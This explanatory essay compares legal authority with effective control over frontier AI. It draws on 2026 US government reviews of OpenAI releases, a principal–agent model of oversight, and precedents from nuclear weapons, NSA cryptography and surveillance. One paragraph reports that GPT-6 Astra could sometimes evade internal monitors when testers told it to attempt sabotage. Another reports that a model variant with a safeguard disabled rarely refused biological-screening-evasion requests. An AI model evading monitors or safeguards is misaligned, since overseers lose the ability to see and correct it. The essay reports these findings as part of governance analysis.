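# Legal authority and effective control over frontier AI

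## What is the difference between legal authority over AI and control of it?

Legal authority over artificial intelligence (AI) is the right to make binding decisions about it. Control is the ability to get the result one has decided on. In a democracy, legal authority belongs to elected bodies and to the courts and officials who act under their laws. Control may lie partly with others, such as the companies that build the strongest AI systems or the intelligence agencies that examine them. Such gaps are old, and economists use the term "real authority" for actual influence over a decision, as opposed to the formal right to make it. The gap became a practical matter for AI in 2026, when the US government began to bargain with companies over individual products.

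A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are companies that train these models. Security agencies, such as the US National Security Agency (NSA), are defence or intelligence bodies that work largely in secret. Labs, security agencies and elected governments all have some influence on the AI trajectory, which is the course of advanced AI. That course depends on choices about what labs train, how the models behave, who may use them and when they are released.

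### Who decided to release GPT-5.6?

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 is a useful example because the people involved disagreed publicly about who had decided it. On 24 June Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to give the model at first only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. Altman told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", but OpenAI agreed. Fortune (2026) reported that by 26 June the company was telling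 customers they would need government clearance.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing office, examined the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source said the administration had given the company a green light, and that night OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July. A White House official rejected that description, telling Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

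This was close to right as a statement of law. Congress can regulate the sale of AI models through its power over interstate commerce, but it had passed no law requiring a permit to release one. The president can direct agencies only within powers that the Constitution or Congress has already given them. California has had a law on frontier models since 2025, but it mainly requires disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how the state implements this law will matter well beyond California. The decision to release a model was therefore left to OpenAI, which, like any company, may sell a lawful product when it chooses.

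On 2 June, President Trump had also signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", those whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", organisations that get early access. Nothing in the section on model releases authorises a licence requirement, and a later section preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The order is therefore narrower than Axios's description of it as barring any mandatory licensing.

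Those powers include export controls. In the same month, the Commerce Department used them to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models, which in effect forced the company to take both off the market. This gave AI companies reason to take the government's requests seriously. Tech Policy Press, in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, found no legal basis for that summer's reviews, only government pressure and the labs' likely calculation that resisting would hurt them more than complying. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls the resulting framework voluntary in name only.

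OpenAI's leaders, two White House offices and the Commerce Department settled the launch date by bargaining. Congress, which has the widest legal power, has no role in these accounts. The bargaining covered who could use the model and when, which is a fairly small part of AI's trajectory.

### Sovereignty, control and the five abilities

Legal sovereignty is the recognised right of a people, through its constitution and elected bodies, to make binding decisions. Effective control is the ability to bring about a chosen outcome in time, know whether it happened, and reverse it. A parliament can have full legal sovereignty but little effective control. OpenAI's managers are an example of the opposite case, since they hold no public office but controlled the release of GPT-6 Astra, a stronger successor to GPT-5.6. They slowed the release to add safety tests, then gave the model first to organisations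 in the company's own access programme, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar notion of control, the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must not be a foregone conclusion. This condition matters in politics because a legislature learns nothing about its own control by forbidding something no company planned to do. The paper also treats control as relative. One group may have it where another has lost it, and the same group may lose it over small matters while keeping it over large ones.

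On this account, control requires a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, enough capacity to deal with any obstacles, and subordinates whose aims fit the overall goal. For an elected government, this requires five abilities: to know, to decide, to stop, to reverse, and to replace the people who decide.

What Congress knows about a model depends largely on when information reaches it. SecureBio, an independent group that tests models for biological misuse, received OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. Its public summary, the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), came out on 2 December, so anyone in Congress who relied on it had to wait until fifteen days after the launch. Labs also use models in their own work before releasing them, or without ever releasing them, which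 the field calls internal deployment. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra and described it in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on launch day. Legislators don't automatically receive what the government learns, either. Executive Order 14409 does not require reports to Congress, and the review framework was still unpublished in mid-October, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*.

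The ability to decide includes setting the standard as well as applying it. Before the launch of GPT-6 Astra, an internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the leaders may approve or reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI also wrote the framework's risk thresholds, including the definition of "High". In November it determined that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the first model at that level it had released outside the company (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

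The people closest to an AI system can stop it most easily. OpenAI's internal monitoring system pages staff who can halt a task that GPT-6 Astra is carrying out. A government can order a company to withdraw a public product, but officials must first find out that a training run or an internal use exists before they can halt it.

Some decisions are irreversible. A lab that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, but once someone has published the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work), no order will bring back every copy. Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo what users have already done with it. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and built a working exploit within 12 hours. If someone used such an exploit to commit a theft, withdrawing the model afterward would not reverse it.

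Last, the public needs some way to replace the people who decide, because the other abilities are worth little if the people who hold them no longer share the public's aims. Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress. The head of a security agency answers to the president, and so indirectly to voters. Lab executives answer to boards and investors, and voters cannot remove them, though governments can tax, fine or sue their companies. Tom Wheeler, a former communications regulator, and Bill Baer, a former antitrust chief, complain in Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026) that AI decisions rest with "a handful of individuals responsible primarily to themselves and their shareholders".

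### The test of a hypothetical vote

Most of these abilities affect the answer to one question: if the legislature voted for an outcome tomorrow, would it happen, how soon, and who could verify it? The question sets aside the difficulty of finding a majority to focus on what a majority could achieve.

The answer varies a great deal with the outcome. Suppose that Congress passed each of the following and the president signed it:

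- No company may offer a certain model to the US public. This would probably happen within days or weeks, and anyone with an account could check.
- Every new frontier model needs a safety licence. This would take much longer. An agency would have to hire staff and devise tests, and companies could challenge the scheme in court as a restraint on speech. The agency would also depend on the labs for expertise, much as the Commerce Department's testers had OpenAI's experts on hand for GPT-5.6.
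- No lab may use a model above some level of ability in its own research. The labs might well obey, but outsiders would struggle to verify it without access to company records or employees willing to report a breach.
- Everyone must delete a model whose weights are already public. This would not happen.

Congress would have firm control over one part of AI's trajectory and, at the same time, almost none over another. A single answer to whether "the government" controls AI therefore leaves out most of what matters.

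### Delegation and loss of control

Legislatures routinely delegate decisions, usually without losing control, because ordinary delegation is informed, limited and revocable. The US Congress lets the Federal Reserve, the central bank, set interest rates, but it wrote the Fed's goals into statute, including stable prices and maximum employment. The Fed's chair testifies to Congress twice a year, the bank publishes its votes and minutes, and the Senate confirms its governors. Similarly, the Food and Drug Administration decides which new drugs companies may sell. It reviews trial data before a drug is sold, applies a legal standard of safety and effectiveness, and can withdraw an approval later. Congress can rewrite either agency's mandate.

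The central bank is the more instructive of the two because Congress made it hard to pressure, and a single senator cannot make it lower rates. The Fed still passes the test of the hypothetical vote because a new mandate would bind it, and people could soon tell from its published rates and minutes whether it had complied.

Frontier AI fits this pattern badly. The labs make their own release decisions because no law gives those decisions to anyone else, not because Congress delegated them with goals and reporting duties attached. The executive branch's reviews look more like delegation, but in their first two months they had no published criteria or defined timelines, as Tech Policy Press pointed out, so their limits are hard to determine.

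The lack of a statute requiring approval before release seems to be weak evidence that Congress has lost control of AI. Companies release nearly all software, including spreadsheets, without asking anyone, and nobody thinks Congress has lost control of it. A legislature has lost control only if it could not get the information, set a limit or take the decision back when it tried.

### Three versions of the claim

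The statement that elected governments have lost control of AI can mean at least three things:

1. Elected bodies are poorly informed about what labs and security agencies are doing.
2. They are informed but do not act.
3. They could no longer act with effect, even if they were informed and agreed on what to do.

These each need their own evidence, and they correspond to the three points where Chin and colleagues say a control loop can fail: sensing, decision-making and intervention.

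The useful evidence on the first version is dates and documents showing what a lab or agency knew, when it knew it, and when legislators found out. Congress knows the outline of the rules, since its own Congressional Research Service has explained the order in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, but it may not know how particular models score on the classified tests. Timely secret briefings to the right committees would be evidence against this version, though they would not inform voters.

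Testing the second version requires a record of hearings, bills, votes and lobbying. Inaction on its own is weak evidence, because legislators may have considered the matter and decided to wait, perhaps with their voters' approval. After the events of June 2026, the advocacy group ARI wrote in *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* that the Senate Commerce Committee planned to consider legislation within weeks. One such plan is little evidence either way, but years of such plans without a law, despite steady public demand for one, would be a good reason to believe the claim.

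The third version is the strongest and the hardest to prove. Proving it requires evidence of failed attempts, or of facts that would make any attempt fail, such as copies of a model that no court can reach, or a government whose only experts work for the companies it wants to restrain. A successful order is evidence against it, but only for the kind of outcome ordered. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models shows that the executive branch could use an existing power to remove a product from sale, but not that Congress could have done the same over the president's objection.

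Congress can lose control over AI without any lab or agency gaining it, and all of them can lose control together. Chin and colleagues make a similar point about humans and AI, arguing that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system acquiring it. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its own chain of thought, the written reasoning that the company monitors, and that the model could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to attempt sabotage. To that extent, OpenAI has a poorer view of its own model than it had before, and no government has a better one. Competition has a similar effect. Axios describes labs racing both one another and Chinese open-source developers, which makes it hard for any one of them to slow down alone.

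Several parties can also gain control at the same time. SecureBio found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, with one layer of safeguards switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them, and the public could read about the problem in December.

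## How can a legislature keep its powers and lose control?

A legislature can lose control without losing any legal powers if it knows too little to use them. The standard economic model of how this happens comes from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), which set out to explain why bosses who could overrule their staff so often approve whatever their staff propose. Aghion and Tirole mostly had companies in mind, but they also remark that a country's president really controls only a few of the executive branch's decisions. The process they describe is more ordinary than gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over more of society's work.

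### The model

A principal has the right to decide, and an agent works for her. Here the principal can stand for a legislature and the agent for a frontier lab or a government agency. They face several options that look alike at first. Doing nothing is worth zero to both, and some options are bad enough that neither wants to choose blindly. The model then has three steps:

1. Both try to find out what the options would bring. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. Whoever succeeds learns everything, and whoever fails learns nothing.
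2. The agent recommends his favourite option, if he has found it.
3. The principal decides.

If the principal knows the options, she picks her favourite and can ignore the agent's recommendation. If only the agent knows them, she accepts his proposal, because she expects to gain something from it and could do much worse by guessing. If neither knows, nothing happens. The agent therefore decides with probability (1 − E)e, where E and e are the probabilities that the principal and the agent, respectively, know the options, although the principal keeps the right to overrule him.

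How much this costs her depends on congruence, written here as a, which is the share of the principal's best payoff that the agent's choice delivers on average. In the simplest version of the model, a is just the probability that the same option is best for both. If her best payoff is 1, she can expect

E + (1 − E)ea

minus whatever she spends on learning.

Suppose, for illustration, that the agent learns the options 90% of the time (e = 0.9) and E falls from 0.6 to 0.1, perhaps because an agency has classified the relevant test results.

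| | E = 0.6 | E = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature decides | 60% | 10% |
| Agent decides | 36% | 81% |
| Nothing happens | 4% | 9% |
| Legislature's payoff if a = 0.8 | 0.888 | 0.748 |
| Legislature's payoff if a = 0.3 | 0.708 | 0.343 |

The legislature's legal powers are the same in both columns. Secrecy reduces its payoff by about a sixth when its interests are close to the agent's, and by just over half when they are far apart. Nobody has measured how closely these interests align for frontier AI, and the answer surely varies from one decision to another. Labs and voters both want models that keep customers' data private. They are more likely to differ on how fast to release a model, or how much risk to impose on people who aren't customers.

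A legislature can also try to bring a lab's preferences closer to the public's. Aghion and Tirole mention recruitment, training, career design and rules that restrict the agent's options as ways to do this. For AI labs, one equivalent would be liability law. If a lab had to pay for more of the harm its models cause, it would have more reason to make the choices the public prefers, even if Congress learned nothing new about the models.

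One objection is that e should not stay at 0.9, because in the full model both sides choose how hard to look, and an agent who expects the principal to overrule him has less reason to look. A principal can even be better off poorly informed. If e rose from 0.3 to 0.9 as E fell from 0.6 to 0.1, her payoff at a = 0.8 would rise from 0.696 to 0.748. This effect may matter for an unmotivated government bureau, but I would not rely on it for frontier labs, which have commercial reasons to study their models whether or not Congress is watching.

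There is also little room to raise e, which is already 0.9. Even at e = 1, the fall in E would reduce the payoff to 0.82 or 0.37.

Accepting the agent's proposal makes sense only while a is positive. A legislature that expects a lab's proposals to do more harm than good should reject them all, which takes no expertise. Aghion and Tirole describe a subtler response in a footnote. If one option would harm the principal and the agent can prove which one it is, the principal can withhold approval until the agent has ruled that option out. Drug approval works roughly like this, since the manufacturer has to supply the trial data. The method works only if outsiders can verify the evidence and the principal has the right to refuse a proposal before it takes effect.

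Because US labs need no approval, their position is closer to what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. The agent goes ahead without asking, and the principal can stop him later at some loss. She stops him only if she discovers a problem and expects to gain more than she loses by stopping him. With AI, that loss probably grows as more businesses depend on the models.

### Adding an agency to the chain

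Aghion and Tirole point out that shareholders have limited control over boards, that top executives may dominate the boards, and that the executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects. Frontier AI has a similar chain of authority. Suppose, again for illustration, that a legislature knows enough to decide in 10% of cases, a security agency in 50% and a lab in all of them, and that the legislature and the agency each accept the proposal from below when they don't know enough. The legislature then decides 10% of cases, the agency decides half of the remaining 90%, or 45%, and the lab decides the other 45%.

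If the agency hires better testers and can judge 90% of cases, its share of decisions rises to 81% and the lab's falls to 9%. The legislature still decides only 10%. Whether the legislature benefits depends on what the agency wants. If the agency's choices deliver 0.8 of the legislature's best payoff and the lab's deliver 0.3, the legislature's payoff rises from 0.595 to 0.775. But if the agency has come to share the lab's preferences and its choices also deliver 0.3, the payoff stays at 0.37 however many cases the agency can judge.

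This calculation assumes that each party's knowledge is separate. But an agency that briefs legislators well would raise their 10% directly, so a government can build its technical expertise with or without giving the legislature more control.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists have long argued over whether delegating to experts amounts to abdication. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes one camp that assumes experts will systematically mislead legislators and another that assumes oversight will keep them in line. In the model's terms, much of this disagreement is about E.

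*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes two main ways Congress oversees agencies, which it calls police patrols and fire alarms. In a police patrol, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative, looking for violations. In the fire alarm method, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agency decisions, complain about them and seek remedies. Because Congress may be relying on fire alarms, little visible patrolling is weak evidence that it has lost control. *Governing in the Absence of Angels* (Johnson, 2003) reports that McCubbins and Schwartz found fire alarms to be the more prominent method, though later data on domestic policy suggested that patrols had overtaken them.

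Relying on alarms takes legislators little effort because other people do the watching. Bawn notes in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* that the prospect of an alarm also deters some misbehaviour. But the people who raise alarms are those affected by a decision, and they have their own interests. Many groups could raise an alarm about a publicly available AI model, including customers, academics, journalists and rival labs.

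Very few people can alert a legislature to problems in a classified programme. The public can't complain about a programme they have never heard of, and insiders who know about it risk their careers by speaking. In *And Congress Shall Know the Truth*, Grossman and Simon (2008) interviewed Bob Graham, a former chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, who called intelligence "a black box" without the journalists, interest groups and academics who watch the rest of government. Graham contrasted it with Walter Reed, a military hospital where Washington Post reporters had exposed poor conditions.

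Members of Congress face a similar problem when they learn something in a closed session, because they can't take it to the press to build support for a change. Public and congressional scrutiny of the NSA's warrantless wiretapping grew rapidly only after the New York Times revealed the programme in December 2005. Grossman and Simon conclude that Congress, bound by its own classification rules, had depended on whistleblowers inside the agency.

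Police patrols could in principle make up for the missing alarms, but secrecy makes them harder too. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Candid Look at the Senate Intelligence Committee* (2013) quotes Mary Sturtevant, who worked for the committee in 1992, describing the committee as "especially reliant on information provided by the very Community we hope to oversee". About a dozen full-time budget staff across both houses reviewed programmes worth billions of dollars. Senators had to read classified papers in committee rooms, or in their own offices with a security officer present. Mike DeWine, a former senator, said intelligence officials answer questions, "but you have to ask the right questions".

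Secrecy is only part of the explanation. Zegart argues in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* that Congress has kept itself ignorant because intelligence work wins few votes and members have little reason to learn about it. Only two of the 535 members of the 111th Congress (2009–2010) had ever worked for an intelligence agency. The House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings in 2005, while Energy and Commerce held 77. Some legislators have preferred not to be told about intelligence work. In 1973, Senator John Stennis said "I don't want to know!" to stop the CIA's director from describing operations abroad.

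Frontier AI involves both secrecy and difficult subject matter, but voters can see its products, which gives members of Congress more reason to take an interest. Outsiders are least able to raise an alarm about the classified hacking tests. Outside researchers can probe a released model, but the threshold is classified and the review framework is unpublished, so they can't tell whether officials applied their own standard properly. Internal deployment can be just as hard to see even when nothing is classified, because no outside customers can notice a problem.

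### Can lawmaking keep up with releases?

Aghion and Tirole also consider a principal who can start investigating only after the agent has made a proposal. Investigating delays the benefits, and the gain from choosing a better product lasts only until a new one replaces it. She therefore investigates less when products are replaced sooner. If she trusts the agent enough, she approves the proposal without checking it.

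Frontier models have had short lives in 2026. These are OpenAI's main releases up to July and those in Anthropic's most capable line, leaving out its Opus models:

| Model | Date | Weeks since the lab's previous entry |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 11 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (selected organisations only) | 7 April | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 9 |
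| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 10 |

*OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (Goldman, 2026) called the gap before GPT-5.5 an extremely fast turnaround. The longer wait for GPT-5.6 included the government's review. OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within nineteen weeks, the latter on 17 November. The two labs averaged about ten weeks between releases.

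Legislation usually takes longer. California's frontier AI law took almost nine months from the bill's introduction in January 2025 to the governor's signature that September, long enough for about four releases at the 2026 pace. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, long enough for about seventeen releases, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during that time. Congress can move much faster in an emergency. It passed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance powers, within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

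These comparisons can mislead, because Congress doesn't need a new law for each model. The Food and Drug Administration reviews new drugs under statutes that are decades old, and a general law on frontier models could work the same way if its definitions didn't go out of date. The difference in speed matters more when legislators have to respond to a particular model, or learn enough to write the general law. Graham told Zegart that senators usually needed four years, half of their eight-year term on the committee, to learn the basics of intelligence, which is long enough for about twenty model releases.

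The need to act quickly also shifts influence towards officials who can act without a vote. The Commerce Department imposed its restrictions on Anthropic's models three days after the company released Fable 5, far sooner than Congress could have passed a bill.

### Threats, reputation and trust

In the basic model, the principal can overrule the agent but not punish him. Congress, however, can punish by holding hearings, cutting budgets and passing new laws, and people often change their behaviour to avoid this. Intelligence officials speak of "the threat of the green felt table", meaning a congressional hearing, and Zegart notes that such deterrence looks like no oversight at all from the outside. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, finds that agency infractions are 18.5% less likely to recur if they have been the subject of a hearing, and that oversight works when the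 threat of new legislation is credible. Congress has yet to pass a law on frontier models, so labs may doubt that it would follow through.

Punishment works best when everyone knows in advance what counts as wrongdoing. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with cases such as embezzlement, where closer monitoring makes the agent behave better. Monitoring would work the same way for a ban on falsifying safety tests. A decision about whether a new model is safe enough to release is harder to police, because the right answer may not be clear to anyone beforehand.

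Reputation makes control difficult to measure. Aghion and Tirole describe a patient superior who builds a reputation for overruling her agents only on important matters, so that they keep showing initiative on the rest. She is in control but intervenes about as rarely as a superior who approves everything out of ignorance. Her agents may also drop proposals that they expect her to reject. Counting interventions is therefore a poor test of control, and Aghion and Tirole suggest also looking at who benefits from the decisions and "who gets courted". In the case of GPT-5.6, the executive branch was courted rather than Congress.

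Agents can also choose to share what they know. In the model, a subordinate gains from informing his superior only if her favourite option would give him a larger share of his own best payoff than e, his chance of learning the options himself. If e is 0.9, a lab that would get 0.8 of its best payoff from the legislature's choice does better by keeping quiet. An agent whom nobody can overrule has no such reason to keep quiet, although Aghion and Tirole doubt that this result would hold in richer versions of the model. The result gives some support to voluntary testing, since labs may tell officials more when the officials can't use the information to block a release.

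Labs deal with governments repeatedly, however, and one that hid a serious problem could lose their trust for years. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes some unflattering facts, including the monitoring problem mentioned earlier and hacking abilities that meet the company's own "Critical" threshold. California's disclosure law may partly explain this candour, as may the expectation that outside testers would find out anyway. But OpenAI chose most of the tests and wrote the account of them, so a legislator without independent testers would struggle to know what was missing.

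## What happened with nuclear weapons, cryptography and surveillance?

Congress recovered much of its control over nuclear weapons after their existence became public in 1945, and it ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records two years after a leak revealed the practice. But Congress gained little when the NSA lost control of cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, to university researchers and software companies.

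### Paying for the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs, had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the Second World War, according to the Department of Energy's *The Manhattan Project*. At first officials drew on money that Congress had voted for other things, such as the Army Corps of Engineers. By 1944 they needed more, so Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, secretly asked congressional leaders, who put $800 million into a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". Catie Edmondson, a New York Times reporter who reconstructed the episode, says in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* that only seven or eight legislators knew. She found no debate about the item in the record of either chamber.

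Even the few members of Congress Stimson briefed could hardly check what he told them. Senator Elmer Thomas, who attended one briefing, had never heard of nuclear fission, and House Speaker Sam Rayburn had never heard of Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research.

Other members of Congress could tell that something was unusual. By February 1945 the project employed 120,000 people, and constituents had passed on rumours of waste and expensive housing. In his *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), Under Secretary Robert Patterson reported "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress. His department had already refused to let a Senate committee led by Harry Truman visit the plant at Pasco, Washington. Albert Engel, a Republican on the House subcommittee for military spending, was threatening to demand an investigation. Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that he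 himself didn't know the nature of the project. He then advised Stimson to show Engel rough costs for land, housing and roads, which Patterson thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being".

These complaints were what McCubbins and Schwartz call a fire alarm, but the representatives who heard them couldn't find out what they were about. Congress still had the legal power to refuse the money. Two weeks before the memorandum, Patterson had told a House subcommittee that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far, declined to answer several other questions, and met no opposition. Refusing would have meant cutting off a project the War Department called vital to winning the war, without knowing what it was.

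Truman dropped his own inquiry at Stimson's urging, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. He got a full answer only after he became president in April 1945. Engel toured the Tennessee site with Truman's approval.

There was a good case for wartime secrecy, and elected leaders agreed to it. But the Manhattan Project was hidden more effectively from Congress than from the Soviet Union, whose spies included a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) reports that the project led to more than 1,500 leak investigations, and describes it as a template for later secret programmes, with their hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress.

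### What Congress took back in 1946

After Hiroshima, the War Department drafted a bill that would have given the military strong influence over atomic energy and made it hard for the president to remove the people in charge. Truman endorsed it, then privately changed his mind. Senator Brien McMahon's special committee held hearings and wrote an alternative, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, less than a year after the bombing.

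The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in charge of atomic energy. The commission owned all fissionable material in the country and any plant able to make enough of it for a bomb. The act also created a category of secrets called "restricted data", which covered nearly all information about atomic weapons and nuclear power. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* explains that such information is "born classified", meaning that it is secret without any official having to decide so, even if private citizens develop it without government help.

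Congress set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, to oversee the commission. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* describes it as one of the most powerful committees in the history of Congress. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", which in practice meant while decisions were still pending. The committee averaged about 20 staff, while the law limited most other committees to four professionals and six clerks. From 1951 the commission also had to submit some of its plans to the committee before acting on them, which gave the committee a chance to block them. The first such plans were proposals to share secret data with other countries, which had to wait 30 days. The committee was fairly passive until late 1949 and took a few years to use its powers fully.

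These gains in the abilities to know, decide and stop went only to the 18 members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where they were. He found out only after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971.

The committee also came to share the aims of the agency it oversaw. Its members wanted more nuclear power, and critics said they neglected safety and the spread of nuclear technology. Craig Hosmer, one of the members, complained in 1960 of a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the commission. The committee was like the security agency in the previous section's example: it knew a great deal, but this helped other legislators only as far as its preferences matched theirs. Congress abolished the committee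 in 1977 and then required energy officials to keep its ordinary committees informed.

People still disagree about whether to copy the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. *The Precedent of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*, an undated CIA paper, warned that similar control over intelligence would create "an almost unworkable situation", though the CIA had an obvious interest in avoiding such control. The 9/11 Commission suggested the Joint Committee as a model for overseeing intelligence, but Congress didn't adopt the idea.

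### The NSA and the cryptographers

In the 1970s, university researchers made major advances in cryptography, including public-key methods, which let people communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key. The NSA had dominated the field and worried that foreign governments would adopt codes it couldn't break, or notice weaknesses in the codes they already used.

The first attempts to restrain cryptography researchers were clumsy. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing from his home address, warned a professional society of engineers that papers at its coming symposium might break arms export law. A Senate committee found that he had written the letter on his own initiative (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*). The society went ahead with the symposium and nobody was prosecuted. The Patent Office then ordered George Davida, a Wisconsin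 engineer, to keep his encryption device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It withdrew the order in June 1978 after protests.

Bobby Inman, the NSA's director from 1977 to 1981, preferred persuasion. He warned in a 1979 speech that open discussion of cryptography could seriously damage the government's ability to gather intelligence. In 1980 he wrote to the National Science Foundation, a civilian research funder, about proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two inventors of a leading public-key method. He said that publishing the likely results would harm national security and that the two should contact the NSA about funding. The foundation funded both anyway. Adleman's grant required him to submit potentially classifiable results before publication and wait up to 60 days for a decision. Rivest's university objected to those terms and negotiated different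 ones.

The same year, the American Council on Education, a university association, formed the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included the NSA's general counsel. They considered compulsory review of all cryptography papers but rejected it, partly because they hadn't been able to judge the need for secrecy. None of them had sought a security clearance. They recommended that authors send papers to the NSA at the same time as to a journal. The agency could then ask for changes or delays. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, but authors and publishers didn't have to follow the result. The NSA's director would choose two of the panel's members and the president's science adviser would choose three.

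By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and found a security problem in two, which it settled with the authors. The scheme had hardly been tested, however. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through, and because papers went to the agency and to journals at the same time, a journal and its reviewers might already have such a paper when the agency read it. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, a law review article, judged that voluntary review had failed and called for legislation.

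Voluntary restraint had worked much better for nuclear physics. In 1940, before the United States entered the war, American physicists set up a committee to review papers on fission and withheld several important ones. One showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got this wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. The American physicists restricted their own publications because many feared a German bomb. Even so, an earlier attempt, in 1939, had failed, partly because they couldn't agree with the leading French researcher.

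The cryptographers had less reason to hold back. Many doubted the danger, which the NSA could explain only "to the extent feasible", and they built their reputations by publishing. Some also thought strong codes would make the country safer by protecting banks and businesses. So the review could restrain only people who already agreed with the NSA or didn't much mind a delay. The same problem would apply to any voluntary limit on AI research, including the NSA's reported 2026 request that labs pause work on code-breaking.

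Congress knew about the dispute. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* urged legislators to clarify the government's role, and the House Committee on Government Operations (1980) published findings and recommendations on public cryptography. Yet Congress passed no general law on publishing cryptography research. This fits the second version of the loss-of-control claim, in which legislators are informed but do not act. However, leaving researchers alone may have been the right policy.

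### The Clipper chip

In the Computer Security Act of 1987, Congress gave a civilian body, now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the job of setting security standards for the government's unclassified computers, with the NSA as an adviser. Six years later the institute backed an encryption standard that the NSA had designed. This is a fairly clear case of one agency holding formal authority while another held the real authority.

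The standard was for the Clipper chip, a phone-scrambling device that the Clinton administration announced in April 1993. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, so that investigators with legal authorisation could combine the halves and listen in. Using the chip was voluntary outside government, but the administration hoped that large federal orders would make it the norm.

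Civil liberties groups and technology companies objected to the Clipper chip, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone whose encryption keys the US government held. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could block the government's access while still using the chip's encryption. Free encryption software was already circulating on the internet. By 1996 the chip was effectively defunct.

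The government had more success with export controls, which carried legal penalties. For much of the 1990s, American companies sold deliberately weakened encryption abroad. But foreign competitors could sell stronger products, and the administration relaxed most of the controls in 2000. By then companies and their customers largely decided how strong everyday encryption would be. Voters had never made that choice through Congress, though many probably liked the result.

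### Phone records after 2001

Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the government ask a court for business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. In 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears such requests in secret, accepted that the section could cover nearly everyone's phone records, reasoning that investigators needed the whole collection to find the relevant calls. The NSA received the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what people said.

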